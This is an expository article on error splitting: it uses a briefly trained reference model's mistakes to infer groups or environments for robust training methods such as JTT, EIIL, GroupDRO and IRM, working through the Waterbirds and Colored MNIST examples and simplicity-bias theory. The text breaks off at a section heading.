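# Splitting training data by a model's early errors to train classifiers that do not rely on backgrounds

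## Groups, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

Error splitting is a way to train a classifier on data in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. A model trained briefly on this data tends to predict from the cue, so the training examples it gets wrong tend to be those where the cue misleads. A second training run then handles those examples as a separate group. This replaces marking the groups by hand, which several robust training methods assume has already been done.

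A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a label y, such as "landbird". Training changes θ so as to lower a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The ordinary recipe, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all n training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

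where ℓ_i(θ) is the loss on the i-th example.

A classifier can have a low average error but a high error on a small part of the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by labelling green images as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the core feature, the property that should determine the label. The landscape is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere.

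"Spurious" has a looser meaning in this literature than in statistics, where it describes a non-causal relationship that comes from coincidence or confounding. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers tend to judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it helps or hinders the task. Arjovsky and colleagues use a working definition of this kind, calling a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. That judgement depends on where the classifier will be used, so one cannot make it from the training set alone.

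### Waterbirds

Most of the argument about error splitting relies on one dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study spurious backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted them onto scenes from another dataset. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

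A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. If the labels are two kinds of bird and the spurious feature is one of two kinds of background, there are four groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) lists the number of training images in each.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Predicting from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
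| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | all right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | all right |

(Readers who go to Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, will find nearly the same percentages in the introduction, but with the two kinds of bird exchanged.)

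Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, in which background and label agree. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. Consider a rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" on water backgrounds and "landbird" on land backgrounds. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, but wrong on all 240 minority examples (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land).

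This counts as a good solution under ERM because the objective weights each group's loss by the group's size. The objective is the sum of the terms (n_g/n)·L_g, where L_g is the average loss within group g, n_g is the number of training examples in the group and n is the total number. Waterbirds on land, the smallest group, have a weight of 0.012, and landbirds on land, the largest, have a weight of 0.73. Lowering the average loss of the largest group therefore reduces the objective about 62 times as much as lowering that of the smallest group by the same amount.

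Worst-group accuracy is the measure that exposes the failure. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, or in the notation of *NeuronTune* (2025):

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}(f, D_g)$$

where D_g is the part of the test set that belongs to group g. The background rule scores zero. Average accuracy on Waterbirds would not reveal this, because of how researchers usually report it. Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. The background rule would get half of such a test set right. But they then weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set when they report an average, and under that weighting the rule scores 95% again.

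Real networks do better than the rule, though by less than their average accuracy suggests. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds until it fitted the training set perfectly, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. This baseline depends on the training settings. Liu and colleagues, who chose settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out images, got 72.6% on the worst group from ERM on the same data, so different papers measure gains over ERM from different baselines.

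Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out. A bird-species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) suggests one possible cause. It marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although all three live on land. Their names contain the letters "tern", so a keyword search for terns would match them. If Waterbirds has the same errors, a classifier that recognised every bird correctly would still score slightly below 100%.

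### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Two training objectives come up repeatedly in what follows. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

where L_g(θ) is again the average loss over the n_g training examples in group g.

Group size does not affect the comparison, so a model that fails on the 56 waterbirds on land has a high objective however well it does on the 3,498 landbirds on land. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. Every training example must therefore have a group label as well as a class label. The finished classifier takes only the image, so it needs no group labels.

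The GroupDRO objective gives a large network little to improve once the network fits every training example, because the loss is then almost zero in every group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO and ERM models trained to that point had the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, which stopped the network from fitting every example, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. GroupDRO therefore needs some limit on how closely the model can fit the training data.

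Group labels can be somewhat wrong and still work, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer them. In the CelebA task, where gender is the spurious feature, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and supplied "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four attributes that have no special connection to the problem, such as eyeglasses and smiling. With the resulting 64 groups, worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was still 78.9%.

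### Seeking a classifier that is best in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, works with environments, which are parts of a dataset that differ in how the spurious feature is linked to the label. In their example, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pasture, compared with 90% in another's. An environment contains examples of both labels, whereas all the examples in a group have the same label. Some papers, including *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), use the two words interchangeably.

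IRM divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into some set of features, and a classifier w on top of it. Writing R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint allows only representations Φ for which the same classifier is best in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that examples with the same value of Φ must have the same average label in every environment.

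Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made to test the idea, illustrates the condition. They took images of handwritten digits, gave 0–4 the label 0 and 5–9 the label 1, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Because of the label noise, shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor in both training environments. But the probability that a red digit has label 1 is about 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. Shape meets the condition because it predicts the label equally well in each.

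The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice researchers use a penalised version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2$$

Φ is the whole predictor and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether scaling the model's outputs up or down would lower the loss in environment e. A colour-based model trained on both environments together would predict with about 85% confidence, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the penalty is positive in both. The setting λ controls the weight of the penalty relative to predictive accuracy.

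In their experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test environment, well below chance. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. A model trained on greyscale images, which cannot use colour, reached 73.0% in testing, close to the maximum of 75% that the label noise allows.

IRM requires less specific information than GroupDRO. Every training example needs an environment label, but nobody has to identify the spurious feature. The difficulty is getting environments that differ in the right way. Two random halves of a dataset have the same statistics, so they are useless for this. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable does produce differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find. This warning is quite relevant to environments built from a model's errors.

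The guarantees for IRM are also limited. Creager and colleagues note that the proofs assume a linear data-generating process and many environments, and they cite a comparison on image tasks in which neither IRM nor its relatives consistently beat carefully tuned ERM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives very simple problems on which the practical form of IRM misses the intended invariance and can generalise worse than ERM. Good results on Colored MNIST are still evidence, but IRM's inventors designed that problem to fit the method.

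### Three further datasets

CelebA has 162,770 training images of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature, since most blond people in the collection are women. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images. In Liu and colleagues' runs, ERM had an average accuracy of 95.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%.

In MultiNLI, a language task, the model must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used negation when they needed a contradiction, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence are correlated with the contradiction label. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of these words gives six groups. In the version by Sagawa and colleagues, the smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

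In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic identities. The dataset is derived from a collection that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) presented in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, for which crowd workers marked references to identities. The usual evaluation divides the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. GroupDRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment mentions any identity and whether it is toxic.

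### What it costs to label groups

Waterbirds needs no extra annotation for group labels, because the people who pasted the backgrounds know which ones they used. In other datasets, someone has to produce the labels. For the toxicity task, an annotator must record every identity each comment mentions, as well as judge whether the comment is toxic. Creager and colleagues add that privacy rules can make some attributes unavailable. Even when there is plenty of side information, such as which hospital or scanner a medical image came from, it is often unclear how to turn it into useful environments. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls group labels "rarely available in practice". The study used an automatic tool called SpRAy to generate them, but label accuracy was as low as 20% for some minority groups.

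Labelling can take little work when one knows what to look for. *SpurCon* (2026) starts from ten hand-labelled images per group, or forty for Waterbirds, and estimates the spurious feature for the rest. Given one random Waterbirds image with each kind of background, its estimates ranked the two in the right order 95.4% of the time. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, the figure was 80.9%.

But collecting forty labels takes little effort only if someone already suspects that the model relies on the background. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the patterns that mislead a network may be invisible to people and that they differ between models, so even careful human labels can describe the wrong groups. The main appeal of inferring groups from a model's mistakes is that it could find the examples where a cue misleads the model, even if nobody has identified the cue.

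## Splitting the training set by a reference model's errors

Error splitting starts from a labelled training set and a reference model, which is a classifier trained on that set. It divides the examples by whether the reference model classifies them correctly. Writing f_ref for the reference model, the error set is

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : f_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

and the other part of the split contains all the remaining examples. Only the predicted class matters, so a narrow mistake counts the same as a confident one. The true label matters too, which means that one can split training or validation data this way but not the unlabelled images that a finished classifier receives.

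The reference model has to make mistakes on its own training data. A large network that trains for long enough fits every example, which leaves the error set E empty. Liu and colleagues therefore stop training the reference model, which they call the identification model, after T steps of ERM. They choose T along with the other settings.

### Where the method came from

Two groups developed this split separately and published it at the same machine-learning conference in July 2021. Liu and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second model on a dataset that repeats each example in E several times. Creager and colleagues proposed Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which divides the data into environments and passes them to a method such as IRM or GroupDRO. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and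 Domain Generalization* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020).

Liu and colleagues justify the split by observing that ERM models of limited capacity fit the groups where the spurious feature helps and fail on the others. Creager and colleagues instead start by defining what makes a set of environments informative, and derive error splitting as a special case.

Researchers in language processing had already used one model's performance on training examples to guide the training of another. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, trained a small model, collected the examples that it never learned, or learned and then forgot, and gave a larger model extra training on them. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a copy of the main model on a small random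 sample. They then trained the main model with less weight on the remaining examples that the copy classified correctly with high confidence. Liu and colleagues also cite Learning from Failure as closely related, a 2020 method that trains the two models at the same time.

The approach is still in use. *ProME* (2026) lists two common ways to infer environments without group labels: using misclassified examples and clustering the features that a model has learned.

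### Finding environments that break the invariance condition

IRM takes the environments as given and looks for a representation Φ that relates to the label in the same way in all of them. Creager and colleagues write this condition as the environment invariance constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ e_2] \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and every pair } e_1, e_2$$

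EIIL reverses the search by fixing the representation as the reference model's output and looking for the two environments that most violate the constraint. If the reference model relies on backgrounds, these environments should differ in how backgrounds relate to labels. A new model must then rely on something else to satisfy the constraint across both.

There are far too many ways of dividing a dataset in two to try them all, so EIIL uses a soft assignment. Each example has a number q_i between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1, and it belongs to environment 2 with probability 1 − q_i. Writing q_i(e) for the probability that applies to environment e, and Φ̃ for the reference model, the loss in environment e is

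$$\tilde{R}^e(\tilde{\Phi}, q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde{\Phi}(x_i), y_i)$$

The objective is then

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \left\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, \tilde{R}^e(w \cdot \tilde{\Phi},\, q) \right\rVert$$

This is the IRMv1 penalty without the square. IRMv1 adjusts the model to make the penalty small, whereas EIIL keeps the model fixed and adjusts the assignment to make the penalty large.

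The algorithm starts from random values of q and improves them by gradient steps (10,000 on Colored MNIST). It then assigns each example to an environment at random, with probability q_i for environment 1, and a new model trains on the resulting environments. The search adds little time on a large problem because it uses only the reference model's outputs. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO alone took 4.716 hours, and GroupDRO with the reference model and the search took 4.737 hours.

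In a two-class problem, one can work out where this search should end. Suppose that the reference model produces a score s_i, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, which the logistic function converts into a probability p_i of class 1. With the usual log loss, example i contributes

$$g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,s_i$$

to the gradient. If the model is right about an example with label 1, then s_i is positive and p_i − 1 is negative, so g_i is negative. If it is right about an example with label 0, then s_i is negative and p_i is positive, so g_i is again negative. For a mistake, g_i is positive whichever the label. The reason is that a larger multiplier w makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss on the examples it gets right and raises it on the examples it gets wrong.

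The objective therefore equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i q_i\,g_i\right| + \left|\sum_i (1-q_i)\,g_i\right|\right)$$

Positive and negative contributions in the same environment cancel. The maximum is therefore reached when all the positive ones are in one environment and all the negative ones are in the other, which is the error split.

A numerical search may only approximate this split. A correct prediction at a score of 5, or 99.3% confidence, contributes about −0.03 to the objective, while a mistake at the same confidence contributes about 5. The objective therefore depends very little on which group the confident correct predictions are in, and the search may put some of them with the errors.

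Creager and colleagues tested how much the choice of environments matters on census records, using a model to predict whether someone's income is above $50,000. They altered the data so that race and sex together predicted income well in training, but the relationship was reversed in testing. IRM had a test accuracy of 17.6% with random environments and 79.8% with environments from EIIL. When they kept EIIL's environments but removed the IRM penalty, accuracy was 69.2%. Without the penalty, training only gave the two environments equal weight, so each example in the smaller one counted for more. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from reweighting the data, which is also how JTT uses its error set.

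### Proposition 1

The main theoretical result for EIIL uses a different measure of violation, the sufficiency gap. This is how far the average label, at the same model output, differs between two environments:

$$\Delta(S, e) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x), e_2]\,\big|\,\Big]$$

where S(x) is the output of the reference model and the outer average is over examples. The measure comes from research on fairness, where a score is "sufficient" if it means the same thing for every group. For example, if a model gives two groups of patients a 70% risk of some disease, the disease should be equally common in both. A gap of zero means that the reference model's output satisfies the invariance constraint.

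In Proposition 1, the label y and a spurious feature z are each either 0 or 1. If the reference model predicts from z alone, so that S(x) = z, then separating the examples with y = z from those with y ≠ z maximizes the sufficiency gap.

1. Take the examples with z = 1. Where label and feature agree, every label is 1, so the average label is 1. Where they disagree, every label is 0, so the average is 0. The difference is 1.
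2. Take the examples with z = 0. The average label is 0 where label and feature agree and 1 where they disagree. The difference is again 1.
3. The difference is 1 for every example, so the sufficiency gap is 1. Averages of labels that are all 0 or 1 lie between 0 and 1, so no split can have a larger gap.

This reference model always predicts z, so it misclassifies exactly the examples with y ≠ z, and the split in the proposition is a split by the model's errors.

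### Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, this split can be much stronger than hand-designed environments. The training set has 50,000 digits in two environments of equal size. A reference model that uses only colour would predict label 1 for red digits and label 0 for green ones.

With the supplied environments, the share of red digits that have label 1 is 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. For green digits, the shares are 0.2 and 0.1. Half the digits are red, so the sufficiency gap is

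$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8-0.9| + |0.2-0.1|\big) = 0.1$$

If we pool the two environments and split the digits by whether the colour model misclassifies them, the error set contains 7,500 digits, 5,000 from one environment and 2,500 from the other. No red digit in the error set has label 1, while every red digit outside it does. The reverse holds for green digits, so the gap is 1.

A large gap for colour is useful only if the split leaves the relation between shape and label intact, because otherwise the second training run could discard shape as well. According to the joint probabilities in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), shape and colour both match the label for 63.75% of digits in the pooled data, only shape matches for 11.25%, only colour matches for 21.25%, and neither matches for 3.75%. The error set contains the 15% of digits whose colour does not match, and shape matches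 the label for 11.25/15 = 75% of them. Shape also matches for 63.75/85 = 75% of the digits outside the error set, so a classifier that uses shape satisfies the invariance constraint.

In ten runs by Creager and colleagues, IRM averaged 69.0% test accuracy with environments from an error split and 65.5% with the supplied environments, while ERM averaged 13.8%. The 3.5-point difference between the two IRM results is larger than the standard deviation across runs for either one (1.5 points with the error split and 2.3 with the supplied environments). The error split also needed no environment labels.

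### The binning shortcut

Creager and colleagues also describe a faster way to infer environments that takes no gradient steps. They sort the examples into bins by the reference model's output. Within a bin the outputs are nearly the same, so the invariance constraint compares only the average labels between environments. The violation is greatest when all the bin's examples with label 1 go to one environment and all those with label 0 go to the other.

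If the reference model is very confident, nearly all its outputs are close to 0 or 1 and only two bins contain any examples. In the bin near 1, the model is right on examples labelled 1 and wrong on those labelled 0, and in the bin near 0 the reverse is true. Sending the correctly classified examples from both bins to environment 1 and the misclassified ones to environment 2 gives the error split, which is what happened in the Colored MNIST runs.

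However, the sufficiency gap does not determine which label goes to which environment in each bin. Sending the label-1 examples from both bins to environment 1 would also give a gap of 1. This splits the data by class label, which is useless for IRM because the average label is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, whatever feature the model uses. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions are optimal, and the one they write out in their appendix is the split by label.

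The gradient objective does distinguish between the two. The table compares four ways of splitting Colored MNIST when the reference model uses only colour and gives each prediction 85% confidence.

| Split | Sufficiency gap | Gradient objective | Shape relates to the label in the same way in both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Supplied environments | 0.1 | 0.09 | Yes |
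| By class label | 1 | 0 | No |
| By error | 1 | 0.44 | Yes |

The gradient objective is zero for the split by label because 85% of the predictions in each part are correct and 15% are wrong. Each correct prediction contributes −0.26 and each mistake contributes 1.47, so the totals for correct and wrong predictions cancel.

The split by label has also occurred in practice. For CivilComments, which has 269,038 training comments, Creager and colleagues used plain error splitting because it was faster than the gradient search and worked equally well. They chose the reference model's settings by the final model's worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. This selected a constant classifier, which puts every comment in the same class. Its errors are all the comments in the other class, so the inferred environments matched the class labels.

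GroupDRO still reached 67.0% worst-group accuracy with these environments, compared with 61.6% for ERM. An improvement after error splitting therefore does not by itself show that the split found a spurious feature. The improvement may come from balancing the classes, which Liu and colleagues found to work about as well as GroupDRO on this dataset.

### More than one spurious feature

Proposition 1 covers a single spurious feature with two values. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that a split must meet in more general cases for invariant learning to remove the reliance on spurious features. First, any spurious information that predicts the label must do so differently in at least two parts, because otherwise a model could keep using it without violating the constraint. Second, the classes must occur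 in the same proportions in every part. The paper proves that the split into majority and minority examples meets both conditions on Colored MNIST, where the two labels are equally common and the two colours are equally reliable.

They also give a case where the method fails. Suppose images have two spurious features, such as the background and a watermark, which are independent of each other within each class, and the background is the better predictor. When the two conflict, the reference model predicts from the background, so its errors are the images whose background is misleading. The watermark predicts the label equally well inside and outside the error set, so the best classifier that satisfies the invariance constraint still uses it.

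The condition on class proportions can fail on real data as well. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to a sentence-pair task, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other.

### Waterbirds and the four-group variant

On Waterbirds, the error set of a reference model that uses only the background consists of exactly the 240 minority examples among the 4,795 training images, and the sufficiency gap is 1. Waterbirds make up almost the same share of the error set (23.3%) as of the remaining images (23.2%), because Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background.

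The two parts are environments because each contains both labels. This suits IRM but is less suited to GroupDRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any environment. Landbirds make up 77% of the error set, so a model could have a fairly low average loss there and still fail on many of its 56 waterbirds.

Dividing each part by label solves this. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use the name "error splitting" for this version, which gives two groups for each class. They applied it to held-out images in order to choose settings. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise form one group for each combination of label and inferred environment. With a background-only reference model, the result on Waterbirds is:

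| | Reference model is right | Reference model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label is landbird | 3,498 landbirds on land | 184 landbirds on water |
| Label is waterbird | 1,057 waterbirds on water | 56 waterbirds on land |

This split recovers the four human-labelled groups without using any background labels. The match is exact because there are only two backgrounds. If there were ten, the errors in each class would form a single group containing images from all the backgrounds that misled the model.

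### Six premises

No real network predicts from the background alone, so these calculations describe an ideal case. Error splitting works in practice only if six things are true.

1. Networks learn some features earlier than others, and the spurious feature is among the early ones. If a network learned to recognise birds as quickly as backgrounds, its early mistakes would have no particular connection with the background.

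2. There is a moment in training when the errors follow that feature. A network that has barely started training makes more or less arbitrary mistakes, and one that has trained for a long time makes almost none. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that methods of this kind have to control the reference model's capacity with "surgical precision".

3. The errors then pick out minority examples. A model can also misclassify an image because the label is wrong, the class is rare or the bird is hard to see. Ghaznavi and colleagues warn that noisy labels and corrupted images can fill the error set with examples from outside the minority groups.

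4. Training on the resulting groups removes the reliance on the spurious feature. GroupDRO and IRM can both fail with correct group or environment labels, and inferred labels will contain mistakes.

5. One can choose the settings without group labels. The stopping time T determines what is in the error set, and Liu and colleagues chose it by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. To label that set, someone must already know what the spurious feature is. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), JTT and several later methods still use group-labelled validation data.

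6. The early feature is the one to discard. A model's mistakes can reveal which feature it uses, but they cannot reveal whether that feature is spurious. Lin and colleagues proved that no method can determine this from inputs and labels alone. They describe a second way of generating the pooled Colored MNIST data, in which colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy in every environment and the reliability of shape varies. The images and labels have the same joint distribution as before, so a colour-only reference model would produce the same error split, but colour would now be the feature to keep.

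## Why gradient descent learns some features before others

Error splitting works only if the reference model learns the spurious feature before the core feature. The usual explanation for this order is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simple functions of the input first. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes a demonstration by Shah and colleagues in which each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained network used only the digit.

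Du then built a training set in which the digit alone did not determine the label. The digit 1 appeared with both cars and cats, and the photograph determined the label. The network used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and the photograph to choose between them. In testing, Du paired the digit 1 with dogs, a pairing absent from training, and the network labelled 99% of these images as cats.

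Both experiments show which features a network relies on after training. Error splitting depends on the order in which the network learns them, and a network that ends up using both features may still have learned one first. In a simple enough model, one can study this order directly by calculating how each gradient step changes the output.

### Three meanings of "easy"

Researchers often say that spurious features are easier to learn, but they use "easier" in different ways. It can mean that the feature's signal is strong relative to the noise. A background that fills most of a photograph affects more of the input pixels than a small bird does. It can also mean that the feature is simple to compute. A weighted sum of pixel values is enough to detect a blue image, while recognising a bird's shape takes several steps of nonlinear processing. Finally, it can mean that the feature often agrees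 with the label.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call a feature's agreement with the label its "predictivity" and treat signal strength and complexity as two parts of its "availability". They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it 85% of the time. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large as the core feature's, networks with hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. In a second experiment, a ResNet-18 classified images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. Hermann and colleagues suggest that size may explain why image classifiers rely more on backgrounds than on the smaller objects in front of them.

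Complexity also trades off against agreement, and the balance depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A network should prefer the predictor p with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label. A simple, less accurate rule is cheaper when N is small, and a complex, accurate one is cheaper when N is large. On a version of Colored MNIST, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

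In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds, and 85.2% of those on water are waterbirds. Encoding all 4,795 labels with these probabilities takes about 1,170 bits, while a rule that recognised every bird would need no bits for the labels. On this account, a network should use the bird only if the bird rule takes at most 1,170 bits (146 bytes) more to describe than the background rule. That is very little for a visual concept, unless the network has already learned something about birds.

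The three meanings are hard to separate in natural data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these patterns tend to be simple because of nature or the way people collect data. Most of the theory therefore uses artificial data, where researchers can set each property independently.

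### A network that starts out nearly linear

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculate how quickly a network with one hidden layer picks up each kind of feature. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is the squared error. Each input is a sum of vectors:

$$x = v_c + v_s + \xi$$

Here v_c is the core feature shared by every example of class c, v_s is one of several spurious features, and ξ is random noise. The feature vectors are orthogonal, and the length ‖v‖ of a feature vector is its signal strength.

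The analysis relies on a 2020 proof by Hu and colleagues that a network of this kind behaves almost like a linear model early in training. If a linear model's weights start at zero, its outputs are close to zero for the first few steps, so its error on each example is roughly the example's label. Each of these steps therefore adds every input to the weights, multiplied by its label and a small constant.

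Every example of class c contains the core feature v_c, so each step adds n_c copies of it to the weights, where n_c is the size of the class. A background s appears in n_{c,s} examples of class c and n_{c',s} examples of the other class, c'. The copies from the other class have the opposite sign, so the net count is n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}. A feature's strength scales both its copies in the weights and its presence in the input, so its contribution to the output depends on the squared strength.

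Theorem 4.1 makes this precise for the full network. After t steps, the contributions towards class c are approximately

$$f(v_c) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(v_s) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where η is the step size, d is the number of values in each input, n is the number of training examples and ζ depends on the type of hidden unit. The theorem applies while t is below a constant times √(d^{1−δ}/η), for some fixed δ between 0 and 1/4.

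Both contributions grow from the first step. In this model, the network does not finish learning the background before it starts on the bird. It learns both at once, at different rates, and the background leads if

$$\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,(n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}) > \lVert v_c\rVert^2\,n_c$$

The difference in counts cannot exceed n_c, so however well the background agrees with the label, gradient descent will not learn it before the bird unless it is the stronger feature.

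### The comparison on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds. The land background appears with 3,498 of them and with 56 waterbirds, a difference of 3,442. To be learned first, the background must therefore have at least 3,682/3,442, or about 1.07, times the squared strength of the bird. The training set also has 1,113 waterbirds. The water background appears with 1,057 of them and with 184 landbirds, a difference of 873, so it must have at least about 1.27 times the squared strength of the bird. In both classes, the background must be modestly stronger than the bird, as well as correlated with the class, to be learned first.

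These figures describe images in which the bird and the background favour the same label. The model's mistakes depend on how it handles images in which they conflict, where a bird of one class appears against the usual background of the other. Suppose both kinds of bird have squared strength B and both backgrounds have squared strength S. Ignoring noise and any constant term, the output in favour of the correct label is proportional to the following amounts.

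| Group | Output for the correct label | Misclassified if |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,682B + 3,442S | never |
| Landbirds on water | 3,682B − 873S | S > 4.22B |
| Waterbirds on land | 1,113B − 3,442S | S > 0.32B |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,113B + 873S | never |

If the backgrounds had 1.5 times the squared strength of the birds, they would lead in both classes. The network would misclassify the waterbirds on land but still classify the landbirds on water correctly. The error set would contain 56 of the 240 minority examples.

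The network learns the landbird and the land background much faster than the waterbird and the water background because 77% of the training images show landbirds. If both classes had the same total weight in training, the threshold would be 1.11 for both minority groups. The imbalance also pushes the linear model's constant term towards "landbird", which makes mistakes on landbirds even less likely. A large enough constant would also put waterbirds on water into the error set.

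Yang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Theorem 4.1. They state in Corollary 4.2 that the network's outputs nearly separate the majority and minority examples within a class if the majority group is large enough and the noise small enough. In the table, the outputs for the two groups differ by 4,315S in either class, however strong the bird feature is. Their method, SPARE, clusters the outputs within each class, so it can use this gap even if every prediction is correct. Error splitting needs the outputs for minority examples to fall on the wrong side of zero, which the corollary does not guarantee.

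### When the linear model has converged

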